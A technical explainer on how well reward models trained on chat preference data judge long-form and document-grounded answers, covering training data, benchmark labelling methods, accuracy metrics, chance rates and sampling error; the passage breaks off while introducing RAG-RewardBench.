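# How well reward models generalise to long-form and document-grounded tasks

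## What reward models learn from chat preferences and what long-form tasks ask of them

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt as a stand-in for human preference. Developers need one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or afford to have humans read every answer produced during training. So they collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then rely on its scores. The language model that writes the answers and learns from the scores is called the policy.

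Reward modelling developed alongside chat assistants, and most public preference data still consists of short replies that people compared for helpfulness or safety. Developers now also want to score summaries, answers drawn from supplied documents, and reports thousands of words long. The most important faults in these tasks are unsupported claims and omissions. Whether a reward model trained on chat preferences penalises those faults needs testing, but the training method and data give some reasons for doubt.

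### Three uses for a score

Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, sort the uses into policy training, inference and data selection.

Policy training usually means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make highly scored answers more likely. The best-known algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), takes small steps. Changing the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) by more than a set ratio in one round of updates does not improve the objective any further. Trainers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a frozen copy of its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this set-up in detail. The loop then repeats on new prompts, often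 for thousands of batches.

In best-of-N selection, a reward model is used at inference. The policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change any weights. Reward models can also be used to select training data. Developers generate many answers, score them, and either fine-tune the policy on the high-scoring ones or pair those with low-scoring ones to make new preference data.

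### From preference pairs to a number

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). To get from such pairs to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, the formula becomes

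P(chosen preferred) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, given its prompt. Training adjusts the model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, so training on the pair would change the model's weights much more. When the chosen answer scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is only 0.05 and the pair has little effect on the weights.

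The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding any function of the prompt to a Bradley-Terry reward gives an equivalent reward, so scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt. A summary that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a chat reply that scores 2. This is a problem for a filter that keeps every answer above one fixed score, whatever the prompt, but not for best-of-N selection, where all the candidates share a prompt.

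The label also records only which answer won, not why. If the better answers in the training data also happen to be longer or more neatly formatted, a model can lower its loss by learning to favour length or formatting. To address this, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) collected separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity instead of preferences, so that a model could learn to distinguish quality from length.

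A reward model's predicted probabilities can be quite accurate on familiar data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) compared these probabilities with how often people chose the higher-scored answer. They found a close match for models trained only on helpfulness data, but limited this result to data resembling the training set.

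### Sequence classifiers and generative reward models

The standard reward model is a sequence classifier, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Developers build it from an ordinary language model by adding a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into a score. That state must therefore contain all the information the score depends on. This is easy enough for a two-paragraph chat reply, but for a long report, a single vector has to represent a contradiction between the fortieth sentence and a footnote in a source document, along with everything else about the report.

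A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after reasoning. An LLM judge is similar, but it is a general language model prompted to compare or grade answers, without special training as a reward model. Both can take their criteria from the prompt, where a user can change them, whereas a sequence classifier's criteria are mostly in its weights. In practice, people often keep the chat criteria. Lambert reprints a widely used judge prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but not faithfulness to a source text.

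Sources differ on which design judges better. Lambert writes that generative models tend to trail the others on reward-model evaluations, while *RRC* (2026) reports that they ranked answers significantly better when both designs learned from the same preference data. These findings can both be true, because models on a leaderboard differ in training data and size as well as design. *RRC* also reports that the advantage nearly disappeared in reinforcement learning. A generative model naturally outputs a comparison, but the training loop needs a number for one answer. The usual workaround, using the probability of the verdict token as that number, lost most of the benefit. The reinforcement learning comparison used AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, so the result on long documents is unknown.

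### What the common training sets contain

Four public datasets with available length figures give a fair idea of the data reward models usually train on. A token is about four characters of English text, so the average UltraFeedback answer is roughly 1,200 characters long.

| Dataset | Size | Source of labels | Average prompt | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | about 162,000 comparisons | crowdworkers | 794 characters | 311 characters |
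| UltraFeedback | about 340,000 pairs | GPT-4 | 185 tokens | 305 tokens |
| HelpSteer | about 37,000 rated answers | paid annotators | 2,492 characters | 497 characters |
| HelpSteer2 | about 10,700 pairs | paid annotators | 713 characters | 1,493 characters |

To build the HH-RLHF dataset, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In one half of the project, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which the dataset treats as the worse one. The instructions said that lying isn't helpful, but the researchers didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and they noticed that workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

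In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in place of human judges. They gathered about 64,000 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to rate the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They excluded overly long instructions when sampling from one of their largest sources.

HelpSteer is a partial exception. Wang and colleagues collected many prompts for rewriting, summarisation, classification, extraction and closed question answering, which typically include a reference text, because volunteers on an earlier project had tended to avoid these tasks. This explains the long prompts, but the answers average only about 500 characters, and prompt and answer together had to fit into 4,096 tokens. The follow-up, HelpSteer2, draws over 95% of its prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT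 conversations, with a small supplement of summarisation, extraction and closed question answering.

Skywork-Reward and PKU-SafeRLHF also recur in the literature. *OpenGenAlign* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists Skywork-Reward as 80,000 pairs covering chat, format bias and safety. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, and reward models are often trained on it as part of a larger mixture such as Preference-700K, which also contains HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and a set of mathematics and coding problems. Before all of these, OpenAI released comparisons of grounded text, with 93,000 comparisons of summaries and 20,000 of answers to questions researched on the web. But each set covers a single task, and the summaries average 37 tokens.

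### Long input, long output and grounding

Papers about "long" tasks often conflate three properties that place different demands on a judge. A long-context task has a long input, such as a question about a set of documents. Long-form generation has a long output, such as an essay or a research report. Grounding means that the answer must be based on a supplied text, whatever the length of the input or output.

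A one-sentence summary of a news story is grounded in a source, but its input is only moderately long and its output is very short. An essay on a one-line prompt is long but has no source document. A question about a 300-page contract has a long input but may need only a one-word answer. A research report written from dozens of web pages is grounded and has both a long input and a long output, which is one reason a reward model's failure on such reports is hard to interpret.

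OpenGenAlign is an example of how loosely the terms "long-context" and "long-form" are used. Its title uses the first and its table of datasets uses the second, but neither its inputs nor its outputs are long by the standards of current systems. Its tasks are to answer questions in a few sentences using attached web passages, describe restaurants from structured data, and summarise BBC articles. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on it reads at most 4,096 tokens. All of the tasks do, however, test whether the output is grounded in the source material.

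*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique that separates input length from grounding. To make training examples with long inputs, Tang and colleagues select the passages of a document that matter for the judgement, have a strong model judge the answers against those passages alone, and then put the irrelevant passages back until the input reaches the desired length. The added text increases the work of finding the relevant passages but leaves the correct verdict unchanged. They also add faithfulness to the context as a separate criterion alongside helpfulness and safety, because they think existing reward models concentrate on qualities of the answer and neglect its consistency with the input.

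Long outputs are also difficult to score because a sequence classifier returns one number for the whole text, whether it is a chat reply with perhaps five claims or a report with several hundred. A single invented figure can ruin the report for its reader, even though it is a tiny fraction of the text.

### Why hallucination and comprehensiveness need the source

Hallucination is content in an answer that the supplied text does not support or, where no text is supplied, content that is false. Comprehensiveness is how much of what the question and the source material call for the answer covers. An invented example shows what it takes to judge them. Here is a notice:

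The Harwick ferry will stop running on 3 March for repairs to its hull. The council expects the work to take six weeks. A bus will replace the ferry on weekdays. There will be no service at weekends.

And here are two summaries of it:

The Harwick ferry closes on 3 March for six weeks while engineers carry out £2 million of repairs to its hull. A replacement bus will run only on weekdays.

> B: The Harwick ferry stops running on 3 March for hull repairs. A bus will replace it on weekdays.

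Summary A reads better than Summary B but contains an invented cost, which can't be detected from its wording. If the notice also included the sentence "The repairs will cost £2 million", Summary A would be faithful without any change to its text. A reward model that scored only the wording would rank A against B the same way in both cases, even though the reason for marking A down exists only in the first. It might still do better than chance over many pairs if invented details tend to be recognisable, for example as suspiciously round sums. But it would be guessing from style, and would fail on the inventions that look most plausible.

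Summary B contains no errors, but a reader who depends on the ferry will turn up on Saturday and find no bus. To check for hallucination, a judge takes each claim in the answer and looks for its support in the source. To check for comprehensiveness, the judge has to start from the source, decide which points matter to this reader, and then look for each one in the answer. Deciding which points matter takes judgement, since a good summary leaves things out on purpose. When a report is written without supplied documents, the input doesn't contain the points that ought to appear, so the judge has to know the subject well enough to list them.

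Zhang and colleagues told their AI judge, OpenAI's o3, to prioritise faithfulness first and coverage second, which favours summary B. An annotator who compares the two summaries for helpfulness without going back to the notice would quite likely pick A, because it appears to contain more. HelpSteer defines "correctness" as including all pertinent facts without errors, so A would lose marks for inventing something and B for leaving something out, and the single score wouldn't distinguish between the two faults.

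The standard of truth also differs. Cui and colleagues define a truthful output as one grounded in the instructions and in real-world knowledge. OpenGenAlign requires answers to keep to the supplied text, even where it contradicts what the model knows. Suppose the Harwick repairs really did cost £2 million, but the notice did not mention it. A judge relying on world knowledge could accept summary A, though a judge of grounded summaries should still mark it down.

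### Distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when the prompts, answers or labels a reward model is used on follow a different distribution from its training preference pairs. Researchers call a test in-domain when it uses the same kind of data as the training set, and out-of-domain otherwise. Zhong and colleagues name weak out-of-domain generalisation as a main cause of fragile reward models. At least five things can change between chat and grounded or long-form work, usually several at once, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself show which change caused it.

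The most obvious difference is in the prompts. Chat prompts are often casual questions, whereas a document-grounded task gives an instruction followed by pages of source text. HelpSteer2 also excluded non-English prompts and those containing program code, because its annotators could not judge them. Every such filter leaves a type of prompt for which the reward model has no training examples.

An answer's style can strongly affect its reward score. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a question about how American presidential elections work, with one reply that admitted ignorance and another that was fluent but wrong. The fluent reply attributed its information to a government website and gave the number of electors as 270, the number needed to win, instead of 538. The models scored the fluent reply much higher. Bai and colleagues offer a partial explanation: a researcher wrote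 the bad reply by hand, whereas the training pairs contained only model-generated text, so the reply was probably outside the training distribution. This is a fair point, but a policy trained to raise its score will also produce text unlike the training pairs.

Long-form tasks also differ from chat in length. The longest average answer in the table above is around 250 words, and a research report may be twenty times that. The relation between length and quality can also change from one dataset to another. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in HelpSteer but 0.06 in HelpSteer2, which came from largely the same team and used the same five attributes. A reward model that had learned to prefer detail from HelpSteer would have been applying a rule that hardly held in HelpSteer2.

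Changing the criteria can make a reward model prefer the worse response. When Bai and colleagues trained models mainly on helpfulness and tested them on harmlessness, or the reverse, the models did much worse than chance. This happened because the two criteria can conflict. When somebody asks for help with a bank robbery, for example, the more helpful reply is also the more harmful one. Something similar could happen with summaries if chat data has taught a model to reward specific detail and the new task penalises unsupported detail, but this needs to be tested.

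Annotators change as well, and they disagree even under the same instructions. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. In HelpSteer2, annotators' chance-corrected agreement on helpfulness, where 1 is perfect, started at 0.47. It reached 0.79 only after clearer guidelines, extra reviews and the removal of about half of all annotations. For OpenGenAlign, Zhang and colleagues had journalism graduates judge 300 pairs that o3 had labelled, and their majority vote matched o3 on 81% of them. A reward model that reproduced the graduates' majority verdicts would therefore have scored only 81% against o3's labels.

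## How benchmarks label long answers and score reward models

To test a reward model, researchers collect prompts, gather two or more answers to each, decide which answer is best, and count how often the reward model agrees. Deciding which answer is best is the hard part. If one of two short programs has a bug, running them shows which is better, but comparing two 3,000-word reports requires judging whether a missing section matters more than an invented statistic. A benchmark score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who or what chose the best answer, and how.

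### General benchmarks from 2024 to 2026

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first public benchmark for reward models. Its 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, fall into four sections: chat (358), harder chat with trick questions and subtly different instructions (456), safety (740), and reasoning in maths and code (1,431). Lambert and colleagues wanted each label to have a checkable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact. In older preference test sets, annotators had disagreed so often that no reward model could score much above 60–70%. Some of the chat pairs are deliberately easy, such as a subset that pairs answers from GPT-4 Turbo with answers from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model.

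Summarisation appears only in a fifth section, which combines 9,000 of OpenAI's summary comparisons with three other older collections. This section has half the weight of each of the others, and its four collections count equally, so the summaries make up 1/36 of the final score, or just under 3%. Later papers often leave the section out. The RewardBench averages in Zhang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues cover only chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model that averages 95% on those four sections may never have been tested on the summaries.

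Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, covered a much wider range of requests. They sorted about 3,200 real user prompts into 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, because they reasoned that preferences change with the task. For example, people want a summary to be concise, but not necessarily a story. Fourteen language models answered the prompts. GPT-4 wrote five key features of a good answer to each prompt, then scored every answer on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues paired answers with different scores, less than 2.5 points apart, to get more than 18,000 pairs. The labels therefore depend on a model's graded opinion instead of a checkable fault, as in most of the long-form benchmarks. But they filtered the prompts by length first, and no scenario is specifically for long source documents or research reports.

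In 2025 much of the RewardBench team produced a successor. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users, in six domains:

- factuality (475 prompts)
- precise instruction following, such as answering without the letter "u" (160)
- maths (183)
- safety (450)
- focus, where the rejected answers respond to a slightly different question (495)
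- ties, where several answers are equally right, as with "Name a color of the rainbow" (102)

Outside the benchmark's ties domain, each prompt has one chosen answer and three rejected ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested judges on the other five domains and left out ties, which don't fit a test where the judge must pick one winner.

Factuality is the domain that comes closest to testing for hallucination. Malik and colleagues mixed ordinary answers with answers from models told to insert subtle errors, and kept an answer only if two LLM judges independently agreed on whether it was accurate. One rejected answer about cricket mentions a "bat-smacking bonus". A reward model needs prior information about cricket to reject it because the domain provides no source text, so the domain doesn't test grounding. None of the six domains tests whether a summary or report omits something important.

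Evidence on whether these scores predict usefulness is mixed. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher *RewardBench* scores went with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models using best-of-16 selection and found a correlation of 0.87 between scores on the team's own benchmark and the quality of the selected answers. They measured that quality on maths, code, reasoning puzzles, short factual questions, instruction following and chat, so the correlation may not hold for grounded summaries or reports.

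### One verdict on the whole answer

Four benchmarks contain long or grounded answers. The two by Zhang and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues focus on answers that depend on supplied text. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) contains long outputs of several kinds, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) contains research reports written by AI agents that search the web.

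| Benchmark | What decides the label | Test items | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGenAlign | o3's verdict, majority of three votes | 1,500 pairs | 77%, 83% and 82% on the three tasks |
| Long-form RewardBench | criteria and scores from GPT-4o, then a check by Gemini 2.5 Pro | sets of four answers; pairs for maths | none in the main paper |
| Long-RewardBench | automatic metrics | 1,000 pairs, 900 rankings | none; no human subjects |
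| DeepResearch RewardBench | rubric scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, then human review | 160 pairs, 138 triplets, 33 quadruplets | annotators agreed with one another on 63%, and on about 85% after discussion |

The simplest method is to show a strong model both answers and ask which is better. For each OpenGenAlign prompt, Zhang and colleagues picked two of 12 models at random and gave their answers to o3. It judges the answers mainly on faithfulness and coverage, and gives less weight to concision and, for answers based on web pages, to whether the answer cites the right passage. It then picks an overall winner. o3 judges each pair three times, and the majority verdict becomes the label.

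Three votes reduce random variation. If each vote had an 80% chance of being right and the errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. But all three votes come from the same model reading the same instructions. If o3 overlooks an invented detail because it looks plausible, it will probably overlook it again, and voting can't correct that mistake.

Like other preference labels, the verdict does not include a reason, so researchers cannot use the dataset to tell whether a reward model is worse at noticing invented details or omitted ones.

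### Scores built from criteria and rubrics

Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a set of criteria for each instruction, with weights adding up to 10, and score every answer against them. They picked one answer at random as the chosen answer and added three with lower total scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the chosen answer with each of the three. They kept the item only if Gemini judged the chosen answer clearly better every time. They used this procedure for general questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, and creative or extended writing. For maths, they checked the solutions instead.

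Criteria of this kind catch omissions better than invented claims. For the ferry notice in the previous section, someone who hadn't seen any summaries could easily write "mentions that there is no weekend service" but wouldn't think to write "does not invent a repair cost of £2 million". With a general criterion such as "is accurate", GPT-4o has to find the false claim itself, perhaps in 2,000 tokens of fluent text, and the second check helps only if Gemini detects what GPT-4o missed. That check also removes close calls, so the remaining items are probably more clear-cut than the choices a reward model faces in use.

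The labels depend heavily on the procedure used to produce them. When Huang and colleagues later had GPT-4o simply pick the best of the four answers, it picked the answer labelled best only 46–60% of the time on the four subsets it had helped to label. This is well above the 25% expected from guessing, but the same model can judge long answers quite differently depending on how it is asked.

Liu and colleagues took their rubrics from two existing benchmarks of research agents. In one of them, ResearcherBench, experts write a list of points a good report should make and give each a weight. OpenAI's o3-mini marks each point as covered or not, and the report's score is

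coverage = (total weight of the points covered) / (total weight of all points).

One question was whether it is better to train small language models by reinforcement learning or by distillation (training on a larger model's outputs). One report scored 10 out of 18 on the rubric (0.56). Another scored 6 (0.33), so it became the rejected report. The rejected report had more recent references and more concrete benchmark results, but the rubric gave most weight to explaining why distillation works better.

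In the other source, DeepResearch Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the criteria itself under four headings: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. It then scores the report alongside a high-quality reference report. The final score is the report's points divided by both reports' combined points, so 0.5 means the report was rated as good as the reference.

Neither scoring method separately checks each claim against its cited source. A report can get full credit for discussing the right points even if it gets a figure wrong, unless the judge notices the error. DeepResearch RewardBench is therefore better evidence about comprehensiveness than about hallucination.

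### Overlap with a reference answer

For most of their work, Tang and colleagues used automatic metrics instead of a judge's opinion. They took questions, long contexts and reference answers from existing datasets, had various models answer the questions, and scored each answer with a metric suited to the task. For summaries they used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both the summary and the reference answer, possibly with gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the two texts.

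ROUGE-L takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it measures wording. In an invented example, the reference is "The ferry stops on 3 March for six weeks." A summary that reads "The ferry stops on 8 March for six weeks" shares eight of nine words in order and scores 0.89, although the date is wrong. "Sailings are suspended for six weeks from 3 March" is correct but scores 0.33, because the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference is "for six weeks". Over whole summaries these scoring errors partly cancel out, but a single wrong date or name, the kind of error that matters most in a grounded answer, still barely affects the score.

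The second part of their method is more helpful. In half of the 1,000 pairs, both answers come from the same model, but the researchers degraded the input for one of them. For example, they cut 4,000 to 32,000 tokens from the context or added 4,000 to 8,000 tokens of irrelevant text. For summarisation, they cut off part of the source document. A summary written from half a document will usually miss what was in the other half, so the label has a known reason behind it as well as a metric. Using the same model for both answers also makes stylistic differences less likely to reveal which one is labelled better.

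However, many of the pairs are lopsided, with the chosen answer typically scoring 40–80% higher than the rejected one. In the rankings of four answers, the best must reach more than 90% of the reference's score and the worst must fall below 15%. A reward model that identifies the better answer across such gaps, with 100,000 tokens of input, can use a long context, but these tests don't establish whether it could choose between two competent summaries.

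### Length, human checks and related judges

In Long-form RewardBench, the chosen answers are longer on average than the rejected ones in every subset. They average 995 tokens against 640 where the answers draw on retrieved documents, and 1,463 against 1,013 for general questions. Huang and colleagues argue that this need not be a bias, because a more detailed answer often contains more useful information. That is a reasonable defence of the labels, but a reward model that simply gave longer answers higher scores would still gain points on this benchmark.

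Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing web addresses from the reports and then keeping only groups whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. The filter may not have worked everywhere, since one of their published examples pairs a report of 6.2 kilobytes with one of 27.0, though links may account for some of the difference. Length matching also tends to remove reports that are better mainly because they cover more material, since they are likely to be longer than the reports they are compared with.

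The journalism graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed with o3 on 81% of pairs overall, with 77% agreement on answers from web passages, 83% on restaurant descriptions and 82% on news summaries. Each task had only 100 pairs, giving a margin of error of about eight points, so these differences don't show that o3 is worse at one task than another. Because the graduates used the same criteria as o3, their agreement is evidence that o3 applies the criteria much as people do, but not that readers would have chosen those criteria.

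Agreement of about 80% is normal for this field. Zhou and colleagues had three people judge 200 pairs from their own benchmark, RMB, and from RewardBench. The annotators agreed with RMB's labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs, and with RewardBench's on 74.8% and 89.1%. Leading reward models score above 90% on RewardBench overall, so they probably match its helpfulness labels more often than people do. The annotators may have missed faults that the benchmark's makers had verified, or the models may have learned regularities in the labels that people don't care about.

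DeepResearch RewardBench used human review to filter items labelled by AI. Three annotators with PhDs or in PhD programmes independently ranked the reports using the rubrics, then discussed their differences. The team discarded items on which the annotators reached no consensus or completely disagreed with the AI. This should make the remaining labels more reliable. But the reported 63% and 85% measure agreement among the annotators, so they can't be used to estimate how often the original AI labels were right.

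Labels supplied by an AI model may be easier for similar models to match. Liu and colleagues reply that neither of their two main judges is among the 19 models tested, that people verified all the labels, and that sequence classifiers, which have nothing in common with the judges, rank consistently across the subsets. However, they do test Gemini 2.5 Flash, which belongs to the same family as the judge Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its score may partly reflect preferences it shares with that judge, and measuring how much would require labels from people who had not seen the AI scores.

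### Metrics and guessing rates

Most benchmarks report one of three figures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model favours the chosen answer. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of cases in which it puts the chosen answer above all the others. Ordering accuracy, which Liu and colleagues report for triplets and quadruplets, counts a case only if the model puts every answer in the right place. There are N! ways to order N answers (N × (N−1) × … × 1), so a model that guesses gets these results:

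| Number of answers | Picks the best | Orders all correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 25% | 1/24, or 4.2% |

A score of 60% is therefore mediocre for choosing between two answers, good for picking the best of four and excellent for ranking all four. Even a capable model scores lower when there are more answers to compare. A model that picks the better answer in 95% of pairs would prefer it to all three rejected answers 0.95³ = 86% of the time if the three comparisons were independent. Because the comparisons share the chosen answer's score, the model tends to get them right or wrong together, so the true figure should be somewhat higher. Malik and colleagues found that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. For a model that starts at 95%, going from two answers to four would explain less than half of that drop, and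 harder questions presumably explain the rest.

Some headline scores mix these metrics, so random guessing no longer scores 50%, as it does on pairs, or 25%, as it does on best of four. Long-form RewardBench combines best of four with pairs for maths, and guessing would score about 32% overall. The published averages for DeepResearch RewardBench use the mean of the best-of-N and ordering scores for triplets and quadruplets, so guessing would score about 36%.

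The scoring of rankings in Long-RewardBench is less clear. Tang and colleagues list guessing rates of 50%, 16.7% and 4.2% for two, three and four answers, which are the chances of getting the whole order right. But their formula gives the share of positions at which the predicted and true rankings match. A random ordering puts one answer in its correct position on average, however many answers there are, so guessing would score 1/N, or 50%, 33.3% and 25%. A score of 15% on four answers would be well above chance if the whole order has to be right, but well below it if each position is scored separately.

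Generative reward models can also score below chance for reasons other than poor judgement. On Long-RewardBench, many lose points because they don't produce a verdict in the required format. Huang and colleagues count an item as wrong if a rejected answer ties with the chosen one. This hardly affects sequence classifiers, whose scores have many decimal places, but a language model that marks answers out of ten often gives two of them the same score. Such a model's benchmark result depends on whether the researchers ask it to score each answer or to choose among them all.

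### From agreement with o3 to agreement with people

A score on OpenGenAlign measures a reward model's agreement with o3. Users want to know how often the model would agree with people, which a short calculation can estimate.

Let a be the share of pairs on which the reward model matches o3, and b the share on which o3 matches the human majority. Each pair has only two possible verdicts. So the reward model matches the humans in two situations: when it agrees with o3 and o3 agrees with the humans, or when it disagrees with o3 and o3 disagrees with the humans. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, then

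agreement with humans = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Zhang and colleagues' own reward model, trained on o3's labels, matched o3 on 85.9% of the test pairs. The best existing model they tested reached 78.1%. With b = 0.81, the results are:

- own model: 0.859 × 0.81 + 0.141 × 0.19 = 0.723
- best existing model: 0.781 × 0.81 + 0.219 × 0.19 = 0.674

The scores fall to about 72% and 67%, and the gap between them shrinks from 7.8 points to 4.8. The formula multiplies any gap by 2b − 1, which is 0.62 here. If o3 agreed with people only at chance, b would be 0.5 and the gap would be zero, however well one model had learned to imitate o3.

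Independence may fail, and the formula could then underestimate or overestimate a reward model's agreement with people. On close pairs, o3 may disagree with people while the reward model disagrees with o3. The reward model then agrees with people, so its real agreement is higher than the formula predicts. But if o3's labels favour something people don't, such as a certain style of summary, a model trained on them may learn that preference and repeat o3's mistakes. Its agreement with people would then be lower than predicted. This second problem applies to Zhang and colleagues' own model much more than to the existing one, so the estimated gap of 4.8 points may well be too large.

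Without the assumption of independence, the two percentages determine only a range. Agreement with humans is lowest when the two kinds of disagreement never fall on the same pair, and highest when they overlap as much as possible. When a and b are both above one half, as here, the range runs from

a + b − 1 to 1 − |a − b|.

For the model at 85.9% this gives 66.9% to 95.1%, and for the model at 78.1% it gives 59.1% to 97.1%. The second range contains the first, so these figures alone can't establish which model is closer to human judgement. An easy way to find out would be to run both reward models on the 300 pairs that the journalism graduates judged and compare the results with the human verdicts.

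### Sampling error

A benchmark is also a sample, and another set of prompts would have given a somewhat different score. If a model's true accuracy is p and the benchmark has n independent items, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The table applies this to the whole OpenGenAlign test set, one of its three tasks, and the quadruplets in DeepResearch RewardBench.

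| Items | Margin at 80% accuracy | Margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | ±2.0 points | ±2.5 points |
| 500 | ±3.5 points | ±4.4 points |
| 33 | ±13.6 points | ±17.1 points |

The margin of error for a difference between two models depends on the sampling error in both scores. If the scores are treated as independent, the 7.8-point gap on OpenGenAlign has a margin of about ±2.7 points, so sampling error doesn't explain it. The margin is probably smaller, because both models judged the same pairs and tend to get the same ones wrong. It is still uncertain how accurate the labels are, and a larger test set labelled by o3 in the same way wouldn't resolve that.

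With only 33 quadruplets, by contrast, each item is worth three points, and the same gap of 7.8 points would have a margin of about ±18. A model that picks at random among four reports will score at least 36% (12 of 33) about one time in ten. Differences of five or ten points between models on this subset mean very little. The 160 pairs are more informative, with a margin of about ±6 points at 80% accuracy.

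Even these margins may be too narrow, because the formula assumes independent items. Zhou and colleagues' 18,000 pairs come from about 3,200 prompts. In Long-RewardBench, the rankings of two, three and four answers to a prompt all come from the same set of four, so one misread document can lower a model's score three times. Researchers can allow for this dependence by resampling whole prompts, with all their answers, when they compute the margin.

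## Tests of existing reward models on answers grounded in supplied documents

Reward models that score around 90% on general benchmarks score much lower when the answers depend on supplied documents. The reason is less clear. The paired answers may be closer in quality, the labels may be less reliable, the model may not state its verdict in the required format, or it may prefer the worse answer.

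### Web answers, restaurant descriptions and news summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested eight sequence-classifier reward models with high RewardBench scores on OpenGenAlign's test set. The table gives their pairwise accuracy (%).

| Reward model | RewardBench | OpenGenAlign average | Web answers | Restaurants | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 88.8 | 78.1 | 70.0 | 83.8 | 80.4 |
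| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 76.0 | 67.4 | 83.2 | 77.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.8 | 67.8 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 93.1 | 74.1 | 66.6 | 77.4 | 78.2 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 92.9 | 73.7 | 64.6 | 83.6 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.4 | 73.7 | 65.6 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft | 90.9 | 73.6 | 66.6 | 74.8 | 79.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 72.9 | 65.0 | 77.4 | 76.4 |

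Every model scored 11 to 20 points lower than on RewardBench and did worst on questions answered from web passages. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models built for chat and safety may not generalise to tasks where hallucination and comprehensiveness matter most.

The drop alone doesn't prove this claim, though it may be right, because the two tests differ in difficulty. Some RewardBench pairs are deliberately easy, whereas OpenGenAlign pairs two models' answers at random, so the answers in many pairs are probably close in quality. OpenGenAlign's labels also record o3's opinion instead of a fault that can be checked.

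The reward models look better when compared with the journalism graduates who checked those labels. They matched o3 on an average of 80% of restaurant descriptions and 78% of news summaries, only three or four points below the graduates. On web answers they averaged 67%, ten points below the graduates. That gap is the best evidence in these results of a transfer problem, although the graduates' 77% has a margin of error of about eight points. A plausible cause is that the web task is the only one of the three in which o3 gives credit for citing the right passage, and chat preference data probably contains few cited answers.

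Length has little to do with it, because OpenGenAlign's documents and answers are fairly short.

### How the choice of pairs changes the score

*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested 45 reward models on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Its 1,485 pairs of answers draw on 18 datasets, six search methods and 24 language models. Four commercial models scored the answers, and Jin and colleagues paired those whose average scores were one to two points apart.

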